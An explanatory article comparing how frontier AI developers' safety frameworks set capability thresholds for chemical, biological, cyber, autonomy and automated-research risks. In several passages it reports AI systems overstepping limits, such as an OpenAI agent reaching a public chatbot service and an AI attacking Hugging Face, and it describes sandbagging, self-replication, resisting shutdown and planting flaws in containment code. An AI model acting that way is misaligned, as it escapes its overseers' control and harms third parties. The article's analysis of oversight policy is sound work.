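# Equal stringency across CBRN, cyber and autonomy thresholds for frontier AI

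## Capability thresholds and what makes one strict

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Many of the companies that build them publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Most of these policies are based on capability thresholds, also called triggers, which are stated levels of ability at which the developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use the model, monitoring of how it is used, and protection of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

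Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Most of the others resulted from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to state when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". They also agreed, as the UK government announced, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risk below that point. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, lists twelve published frameworks, nine of which have capability thresholds.

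The thresholds cover several kinds of danger, and the way developers write them doesn't guarantee that they are equally stringent. Stringency here means how little risk a threshold allows before it requires safeguards.

### From test result to safeguard

A threshold consists of a trigger and the safeguards it sets off. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle as "if-then": if a model exceeds a certain capability level, then stricter protections apply.

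OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company applies a threshold. Staff begin with a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, and identify the ability that the harm depends on. They then test for that ability using the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses, since a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. An internal committee compares the results with the threshold. If the model has crossed it, the committee reviews the planned safeguards and recommends for or against release, and the company's leadership decides. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, treats the review of safeguards as a separate threshold. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses "enabling capability threshold" for the point where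 danger begins and "acceptable deployment threshold" for the point where safeguards have reduced it enough.

OpenAI's upper cyber threshold, called Critical, applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on early tests, it could not rule out that an unreleased model named Astra met this threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security controls, and it added monitors of the model's reasoning that could trigger a security response. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold.

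### Three domains, one of them double

Frameworks concentrate on CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), cyber and autonomy. The typical CBRN fear is that a model will guide a small group with basic scientific training through making and releasing a known pathogen, which used to require experts. In practice, most CBRN thresholds concern chemistry and biology. OpenAI and Meta name only those two, Magic and G42 name only biology, and xAI's benchmark for the whole domain consists of biology and chemistry questions, as METR records. OpenAI's stated reason for omitting nuclear weapons is that a bomb takes fissile material and classified knowledge, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

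In the cyber domain, attackers use a model to find software weaknesses and break in faster, or at larger scale, than they could alone. The Frontier Model Forum's suggested starting points for analysis include a cyber attack that sets off a financial market crash.

Autonomy covers two dangers that have little in common, one of which is harmful action by the AI system itself. The developer Magic, for example, has a threshold for a model that could support itself through cybercrime and spend the proceeds on copies of itself. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a far milder event that has already happened, in which an OpenAI agent got through to a public chatbot service during a training task. According to the report, this was one of several security incidents that TechCrunch linked to a pause in OpenAI's training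 runs.

The other danger is the automation of AI research. If models did the work of AI researchers, new capabilities might arrive faster than people could test and contain them. The harm would come indirectly, for example through a weapon or a system that escapes control. OpenAI used to track both dangers under one heading, "Model Autonomy". In 2025 it split them, kept a threshold for self-improvement, and moved self-replication to a list of subjects for further research. A comparison that uses the term "the autonomy threshold" can therefore mix up the two dangers.

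### Three kinds of limit

A capability threshold is one of three kinds of limit in use or under discussion, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. Training compute is easy to measure and known early, but it is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce a dangerous model with less computation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using it only as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look.

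A risk tolerance is the most harm, stated as likelihood and severity, that a developer or regulator will accept. Koessler and colleagues, like several other authors, call this a risk threshold. Other industries have long had such limits. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable. Because these limits have units, anyone can compare the limits for two hazards and see which is tighter. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared limits for AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. But as of 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm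 they would accept.

Capability thresholds fall between the two. Tests can show whether a model solves a class of laboratory or hacking problems, but nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability that its release will lead to an attack. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls capability thresholds an effective compromise for that reason. The drawback is that a capability threshold specifies what a model can do, but not how much damage would follow.

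A recent proposal from OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, would add a limit on general capability. They suggest common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and on other evaluations. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. Applying the same numerical limit to every domain would not equalize risk, since a model at a given perplexity may be far more dangerous in one field than in another. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories.

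### Marginal and residual risk

A threshold can be about marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it, or residual risk, which is what remains after safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a serious biological attack is 1% without a certain model, 3% if its developer releases it without safeguards, and 1.4% if it is released with filters and monitoring. The model's marginal risk is two percentage points before safeguards, and it accounts for 0.4 points of the residual risk.

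How strict such a threshold is depends on the baseline, meaning what people could do without the model. OpenAI measures help to would-be weapon makers against the tools available in 2021. Meta looks for outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools, and it counts rival frontier models among those tools. Two companies could use the same phrase, such as "significant help", and mean different amounts, because Meta's baseline rises with every release by a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which each new model adds a little risk and the total keeps growing, though no single addition crosses a threshold. A fixed baseline avoids this, but the forum also argues that it may hold a careful developer back while less careful ones go ahead.

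### Why the wording does not reveal the stringency

A typical biological trigger might be summarized as "helps an undergraduate make a weapon", and a typical cyber trigger as "finds unknown flaws in hardened software". The first describes a person and the help that person receives, while the second describes a machine's performance against a target, so the two have no common unit of measurement.

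To compare how strict the biological and cyber thresholds are, an analyst would need information that neither threshold's wording contains. For the biological threshold, the analyst would need to know how many people with the relevant training want to kill on a large scale, how many of them could already do so unaided, what fraction of the rest the model would enable to do so, and how many deaths each success would cause. For the cyber threshold, the analyst would need to know how many attackers could get hold of the model, how quickly defenders (who may have the same model) would fix the flaws, and how much damage the successful break-ins would do.

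A threshold's strictness depends on how much harm models just below it can do, not on how hard the task sounds. Breaking into hardened systems without human help is harder than explaining a laboratory protocol, but a threshold set there is still strict if models just short of it can do little damage. It is lenient if those models can already empty bank accounts and shut down hospitals.

Developers' labels for their levels are no better a guide. OpenAI associates "High" in biology with a significant increase in the likelihood of terrorist attacks, whereas "High" in self-improvement means that a model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable engineering assistant, which the company treats as an early warning. OpenAI does apply the same minimum for severe harm in all domains: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But this minimum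 does not specify how likely such harm becomes when a model reaches the threshold. Koessler and colleagues argued that if developers set capability thresholds without reference to risk, the thresholds may correspond to different levels of risk for different capabilities, and safety effort would then go to the wrong places.

### What determines stringency

A threshold's strictness depends on the capability it specifies, the harm expected at that level, the test used to detect that capability, and the safeguards that follow.

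Small changes in how a threshold defines a capability can make a large difference to when a model reaches it. Anthropic had a trigger for AI that compresses two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 the company chose the rate of progress, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers' productivity could well double before the rate of progress does, because progress also depends on computing power, so the chosen reading probably takes effect later. Comparing domains requires asking whether the frameworks name capabilities of similar weight in each, and whether an outsider could tell that a model has reached one.

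Expected harm is the probability of each harmful outcome times its size, summed over all outcomes in a stated period. It can change while the capability stays the same, for instance if more malicious people gain access or society improves its defences. Comparisons across domains are disputed, partly because deaths, dollars and loss of human control need a common measure before they can be added, and partly because the evidence for the probabilities is better in some domains than in others. Even with good figures, it remains open whether thresholds should be set at equal expected harm or whether some dangers deserve a stricter threshold.

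A developer can act only on what its tests detect. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users keep finding ways to get more out of it. Anthropic's review of its first year under its policy found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold scaling buffer that the policy called for, which was meant to keep a model from passing the dangerous level between tests. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal, but a weak test still makes a threshold more lenient than its text. A developer can also be stricter than the text, as OpenAI was when it tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before it confirmed the result. Even where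 the written triggers match, biology, cyber and autonomy may differ in how likely a test is to catch a dangerous ability and in the margin left for error.

A threshold's strictness also depends on the safeguards it triggers, and the same rating can lead to quite different treatment. GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper OpenAI model, met the Critical cyber threshold in October 2026 and was released to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users with the protections built for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a model made to find and exploit security flaws, received the same rating about a week later but was released only to a small group of vetted customers. This difference may be entirely sensible, but readers can't infer it from the "Critical"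 rating alone.

Developers can also loosen safeguards without changing the threshold that triggers them. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's current policy commits the company to certain protections at its chemical and biological thresholds whatever competitors do, but presents other measures only as recommendations to the whole industry.

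Safeguards also cost money and take time. The monitoring OpenAI introduced for Astra had a computing overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An economist would therefore ask how much risk each additional dollar removes in each domain, and whether shifting effort between domains would prevent more harm. A sceptic would ask whether developers accept more risk from the capabilities that earn the most. Customers pay for skill at writing software, which is close to skill at finding flaws in it, but hardly anyone pays for help with a pathogen.

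## What developers' frameworks say for each domain

Developers revise their frameworks often, so a comparison needs dates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, its fifth edition in under five months. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025 and were still in use in August 2026, when OpenAI repeated the Critical cyber threshold almost word for word in its announcement about Astra. Later that month the company was looking to revise the framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

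Google DeepMind's thresholds below come from its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, Meta's from its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, and xAI's from its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. All three companies may have changed their wording since.

Anthropic has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) and one for automated research. For each, it lists its own planned safeguards and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It uses "catastrophic" to refer to existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and gives no figure for deaths or financial losses.

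OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three domains. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. Models that reach High need adequate safeguards before release, and models that reach Critical also need them during development.

### Chemical and biological weapons

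| Threshold | Who gets help | Baseline | Outcome | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | None stated | Making or obtaining, and using, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Misuse filters, access controls, attack testing, protection of weights |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | A new weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | The same protections for more uses; advice to policymakers |
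| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Security controls; misuse safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | None stated | A highly dangerous new threat, or unaided production of a regulated or new biological one | Halt to development until a Critical standard exists; contributions to public policy and pandemic preparedness |
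| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Chosen reference scenarios | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Reviewed safety argument before general release; protection of weights |
| Meta | Less skilled actors for known weapons, skilled ones for high-impact weapons | Existing tools, including rival models | Spread of known weapons, or development of new ones | At High, no release until risk falls; at Critical, halt to development |
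| xAI | Any user | None | The model answers restricted questions | Answer rate below 1 in 20 |

Anthropic and OpenAI set nearly the same threshold for people with basic training. The clearest difference is that OpenAI fixes its baseline at 2021, before ChatGPT existed, while Anthropic gives none. Anthropic's staff could therefore, in principle, discount help that other chatbots already provide. OpenAI also includes any known biological or chemical threat, whereas Anthropic includes only weapons with the potential for catastrophe. OpenAI's rule is probably only a little stricter, because its whole framework is about harms on the scale of thousands of casualties.

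The thresholds for new weapons differ more. Anthropic's threshold is based on a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates from leading universities. A model crosses it if this team could use the model to design, test, formulate and spread a new agent without recruiting one of the world's leading specialists, of whom Anthropic suggests there are hundreds. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model that solved the design problem but left the team needing a specialist in formulation could therefore be Critical at OpenAI but below Anthropic's threshold. Unlike Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that uses laboratory tools to produce a known, regulated biological agent by itself.

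The responses differ even more than the triggers. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats. It recommends that the industry go further and reach roughly level 4 on the five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute, but it doesn't promise to reach that level on its own. The frameworks differ in stringency as well as wording, because a similar ability would stop work at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

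OpenAI's heading also covers more than its tests do. The company prioritizes biological tests because it holds that biological weapons could do more harm, and it uses the results to indicate chemical capability too. These tests might miss a model that is unusually strong only in chemistry.

xAI's limit is of another kind. A count of how often a model answers forbidden questions measures the safeguards, not the ability behind them. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is an acceptable deployment threshold without an enabling capability threshold. A very dangerous model can pass if it refuses reliably, and a harmless one can fail. The figure of 1 in 20 looks precise, but it can't be ranked against a threshold such as OpenAI's without knowing what the answered questions would enable someone to do.

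### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Google DeepMind's threshold covers CBRN as a whole. Anthropic also grouped these risks under CBRN, and in March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes with CBRN development. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework has no nuclear or radiological threshold.

OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons among its research categories, which cover capabilities that might cause or contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five of its criteria for a threshold. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An extremely severe danger can therefore have no threshold because nobody can measure it well. OpenAI prioritizes nuclear over radiological research because it expects nuclear harm to be much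 greater. It also trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and tests those refusals.

A developer that sets no threshold for a danger does not necessarily tolerate it, but has named no test result that would require it to do more. OpenAI's argument that a nuclear bomb needs fissile material and classified knowledge is weaker for radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

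### Cyber attacks

| Threshold | Who or what acts | Baseline | Outcome | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, High | No particular attacker | Existing bottlenecks in cyber operations | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and use of relevant flaws | Security controls; safeguards against misuse and, for large-scale internal use, misalignment |
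| OpenAI, Critical | The model, without human help or given only a goal | None stated | Working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Halt to development until a Critical standard exists |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber attackers | None stated | Additional expected harm at severe scale from high-impact attacks | Reviewed safety argument before general release; protection of weights |
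| Meta | The model, or fraudsters who use it | Existing tools, including rival models | Break-in to a well-protected company network, use of unknown flaws before defenders can fix them, or widespread damage from scams | At High, no release until risk falls; at Critical, halt to development |
| xAI | No separate capability level | – | – | Refusal of restricted questions |

Most of these thresholds describe work that a machine can do, so unlike the biological thresholds, they don't depend on who receives help. Testers can therefore run a model against a copy of a real network and see whether it gets in. But OpenAI does not define "reasonably hardened" or "operationally relevant", and a tester who chose easier targets would find that a model reached High sooner.

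OpenAI has two worries about models that reach its High threshold for cyber. The first is that attackers could do more of what they already do, which may upset the balance between attack and defence. The second is that a model that can also act by itself for long periods might evade OpenAI's own monitoring and isolation, which could leave the company unable to track any other risk. The second worry is why this threshold calls for protection against the model itself. A forum analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. That is true of the thresholds, but OpenAI's plans for long-range autonomy, one of its research categories, include a report on such safeguards for a High or Critical model in any domain.

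When OpenAI applied its Critical response to Astra, it paused only the internal work that did not meet its stricter controls, and wrote that it had taken these steps so that further development could happen safely. By 3 September it had released the model, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections. OpenAI followed its framework if those protections meet the Critical standard, but the 2025 text had not yet specified that standard, and outsiders cannot check. The word "halt" in the table is therefore stricter than what a developer may do when it reaches the Critical threshold.

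Anthropic's omission of cyber is the largest gap in any of these frameworks, given how much its rivals have written about it. The company does have cyber safeguards. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), the program adjusts Claude's safeguards to allow legitimate defensive work. This exemption would be unnecessary if other users faced no restrictions.

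Anthropic also uses its models to find flaws for others to fix. For reports it sends from January 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after telling the software's maintainers, down from 90, because another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Faster disclosure presses maintainers to fix flaws before attackers find them, but it may also give attackers details of unfixed flaws sooner.

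Anthropic's cyber safeguards don't depend on a cyber threshold. Anthropic says its framework covers the catastrophic risks it prioritizes, while its Usage Policy and research on societal impacts deal with other concerns. A model with strong hacking skills could still cross the framework's threshold for misaligned systems if it had enough access to sabotage something important. But the framework doesn't state a level of skill at which Anthropic must do more to stop a criminal from using Claude to hack a hospital. The cyber safeguards may be strict or lax in practice, and the framework gives no way to find out. The commitment is unequal because Anthropic could loosen these safeguards without breaching any threshold, which it couldn't do for chemical and biological weapons.

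### Harmful action by the AI system itself

| Threshold | Ability or behaviour | Baseline | Outcome | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, in a system with wide access that people rely on heavily | None stated | Sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | Published account of capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk |
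| OpenAI | Research categories, no threshold | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, two levels | Awareness of its situation and stealth | No added safeguards at the lower level; automated monitoring of the model's reasoning at the upper one | Google DeepMind cannot rule out that the model seriously undermines human control | Automated monitoring at the lower level; further research at the upper one |
| Meta | No threshold | – | – | – |
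| xAI | Dishonest answers on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure | None | None stated | Dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 |

Anthropic describes this as a capability or usage threshold, so a model can cross it without becoming more capable if a company gives it more access or relies on it more. Anthropic expects the problem to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The threshold applies early because sabotage only has to be plausible.

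Anthropic's response is correspondingly light. The company promises to describe the risk in its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, and expects to be able to argue that its systems won't carry out such sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes that argument in eight claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The assessment also includes a review by Claude. Terms such as "very unlikely" show how confident the company is, but they don't set a point at which it would have to stop.

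Google DeepMind's levels have the same weakness in a different form. The phrase "cannot rule out" is demanding because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But in the 2025 edition, the company attached no explicit risk acceptance criteria to its misalignment levels. If a model reached one, outsiders would not know how much remaining risk the company would accept before releasing it. xAI gives a number, but a model that lies in 49% of the test cases would meet it. That limit is lenient by any ordinary standard of honesty, and the test measures something well short of loss of control.

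OpenAI has no threshold here, but four of its five research categories concern this danger. Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyber attack, without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation means the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources while committing crimes that add up to severe harm. The other two are sandbagging, which means performing worse in safety tests than in real use, and undermining safeguards, for example by planting flaws in the code meant to contain the model.

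OpenAI plans to address sandbagging by using test methods that overcome it or by assuming a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. For autonomous replication, it plans only to set a proper threshold. It is waiting because its risk models are not yet mature enough. It also excludes replication that relies on abilities it tracks elsewhere, so a model that funded its copies through hacking might fall under the cyber thresholds instead.

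Since then, OpenAI has added protections that do not depend on a capability threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the added urgency to early evidence about Astra, rapid progress in OpenAI's internal research, and an incident in which OpenAI's own AI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and that enhanced monitoring is now compulsory for advanced models that can use external tools.

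In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. The training itself would trigger such a requirement, so a weak test could not delay it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, likewise arranges safeguards by stage, from research in isolated environments to internal use and public release. The absence of an autonomy threshold is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's current practice than it was in 2025.

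### Automated research

| Threshold | Measure | Baseline | Outcome | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles | The expected rate, and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI | Other threats develop very quickly | Security research, logging of critical work, alignment tests, external review |
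| OpenAI, High | Help equal to a strong mid-career engineer for every researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Early warning of faster progress | Security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in one-fifth of the time, for several months | The pace of 2024 | New risks appear faster than people can find and contain them | Halt to development until a Critical standard exists |
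| Google DeepMind | AI progress speeds up substantially, or models automate whole research teams at comparable cost | Historical rates of progress | Faster growth of other risks | Stronger protection of weights than for CBRN or cyber |
| Meta, xAI | No threshold | – | – | – |

Here Anthropic and OpenAI both define their triggers as multiples of a rate of progress, so the two can be compared. Anthropic's trigger is twice the normal rate, and OpenAI's Critical trigger is five times the 2024 rate. In Anthropic's example, AI developers would normally achieve a ninefold improvement in a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better methods. At twice that rate, they would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Five times the rate, if it lasted a year, would produce an improvement of about 59,000-fold (9⁵). The two companies don't measure progress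 in quite the same way, and their baselines differ, but no plausible adjustment for these differences would make the triggers equal.

This makes Anthropic's trigger stricter on speed, although it also has to be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that still greater acceleration will follow. Anthropic clarified in version 3.4 that the test applies to the overall rate of progress. If AI tools made progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but a shortage of computing power kept the overall rate the same, the test would not be met, because Anthropic would expect the existing trend to continue. OpenAI's alternative test, a superhuman research agent, might also be met before any fivefold speed-up. OpenAI's High level comes earlier still, but requires only security controls.

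The comparison reverses for safeguards, where OpenAI's text would stop development and Anthropic promises a programme of work. Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development, have AI search them for threats, and subject its Risk Reports to outside review. It also aims for internal testing that finds more ways around its misuse filters than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached that goal in October, but it made the comparison on filters against biological weapons. The result is useful evidence about one kind of misuse, though it doesn't establish that the company could control a model that does most of its research.

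Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are much tougher. Developers would have to show that even malicious insiders could not use the models to cause catastrophe, with controls that bind employees "up to and including the company's CEO". If those recommendations were commitments, Anthropic would have the strictest research threshold of the five companies.

### Comparing the units

The thresholds mainly measure one of three things: how much a system helps a person, whether it can perform an act alone, or the rate of research progress. Thresholds that measure different things can still be equally stringent.

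In a few places, however, the units match across domains. OpenAI's Critical levels for biology and cyber both include a model that completes the dangerous work without a human. In biology, producing one regulated or new biological threat is enough. In cyber, the model has to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. The lower count for biology may be reasonable, because a single biological agent could kill a very large number of people.

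Google DeepMind comes closest to a common standard. Its CBRN and cyber thresholds both refer to additional expected harm at severe scale, which is the quantity an analyst would want to equalize. But the company gives no probability or figure for the harm, so two teams could apply the same phrase very differently. Its misalignment levels do not use the phrase.

The safeguards are easier to compare, because a duty to halt or to publish means about the same thing in any domain. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at the Critical level in all three of its domains, and for biology and chemistry it also includes a promise to contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness. At the High level, the safeguards are most demanding for cyber and least demanding for self-improvement, which is defensible if High self-improvement really is only an early warning.

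Anthropic treats the domains less evenly. It promises to publish a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed for chemical and biological, misalignment or automated-research risks. This promise does not cover cyber risks. For models it uses only internally, a similar promise covers misalignment and automated research, but not chemical and biological weapons.

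Anthropic's promises to delay development are narrower still and apply only to models that cross the automated-research threshold. It would delay such a model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one and it could not yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained. It would also delay if all its competitors at that level had strong safeguards and its own were weaker. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too. But a model that crossed only the novel-weapons threshold, and could help a team cause something worse than COVID-19, would not trigger any commitment to delay.

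## What outside assessments found vague or uneven

Several groups outside the companies have graded frontier safety frameworks or criticised them at length. SaferAI, a non-profit that researches AI risk management, produced the most detailed assessment. It scored twelve frameworks and gave eight of them 20% or less. It also found that no developer had defined, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. These findings are good evidence that the frameworks are vague, but the assessments provide much less evidence on whether developers are stricter about some dangers than others.

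### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI published its study in December 2025 and later revised it, changing some of the figures. The study grades the frameworks, whereas METR's survey records what they have in common. SaferAI's researchers took 65 criteria from risk management standards in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave each a weight. They then scored every framework on every criterion, 780 scores in all, from 0% for something the developer never mentions to 100% for the best possible treatment. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

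In the revised version, the median framework scored 18%. Anthropic's came first with 34%, OpenAI's got 33%, and Cohere's came last with 8%. SaferAI knew that it was holding a young industry to the standards of much older ones, so it also calculated the score a developer would get by copying the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion. That score was 54%, three times the median. Much of the median framework's shortfall therefore concerns practices that at least one AI company already has in writing.

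This is less true of thresholds. Only one of the four equally weighted groups of criteria, risk analysis and evaluation, deals with thresholds and tolerances. The median score in that group is 17%, and a developer that copied all the best provisions would score only 39%, the lowest figure for any group. SaferAI suggests the necessary methods may not exist yet.

### Missing tolerances and undefined words

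All twelve developers scored below 25% on risk tolerance. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. Meta did best because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent in each domain it covers, such as widespread economic damage from scams. xAI gives figures for misuse of more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's figures are higher.

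No developer combines the size of a harm with a probability, and Koessler and colleagues found much the same in 2024. A company that accepted a one in ten chance per year of a thousand deaths could therefore publish the same sentence about severity as a company that accepted a one in ten thousand chance. SaferAI also found that no developer documents how it arrived at its risk tolerance.

The capability thresholds are also vague. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for quantifying them, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift", where uplift is how much a model improves someone's ability to cause harm. One tester might call a 10% increase in attacks "meaningful" while another might require attacks to double, and both would be applying the threshold as written.

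Ten of the twelve developers also scored 10% or less on monitoring dangers outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled. These changes can make a threshold less strict in practice even if its wording stays the same. No developer demonstrated that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reaches a similar verdict, reporting that thresholds are "rarely quantitative". The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven AI and governance experts to grade nine companies. The panel did its own grading, but the institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so the agreement between the two assessments counts for less than if they had been fully independent.

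According to an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it defined its thresholds. Anthropic had written that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", and shared its list of worrying CBRN capabilities only with selected organizations.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, found the same gap without giving marks. Their critique, part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers five frameworks. They asked whether each framework would let a developer estimate the total risk it imposes on society and stop if that risk was too high. In their view, none would, because no developer stated how much residual risk it would accept or provided any way to assign probabilities. They also argue that a developer can't calculate total risk from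 a list of known dangers, because the list leaves out dangers nobody has thought of.

Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough, yet the same policy called for a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that a low risk estimate would justify the omission, but a lack of understanding does not. They also think anyone who built superintelligence with today's knowledge would most likely cause a disaster, so they would probably object to any probability a developer published. Their point about the missing probabilities doesn't depend on that belief.

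### Differences between domains

Some of SaferAI's scores can be used to compare domains, although that was not its aim. On measures against loss of control, which it calls assurance processes, the median score was 6% and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. On measures against misuse, every developer scored at least 10%, above the median for loss of control, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 40%.

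That is the closest any of these assessments comes to measuring a difference between domains. It measures how fully developers describe and verify their safeguards, which is different from how strict they are, since a one-line promise to halt development is stricter than ten pages on filters.

Tolerances also differ by domain. xAI states one for misuse but, according to SaferAI, none for loss of control. The Future of Life Institute lists xAI's limit on dishonest answers as a numerical threshold for loss of control. The two accounts are compatible because that limit applies to a score on an honesty test, not to an amount of harm.

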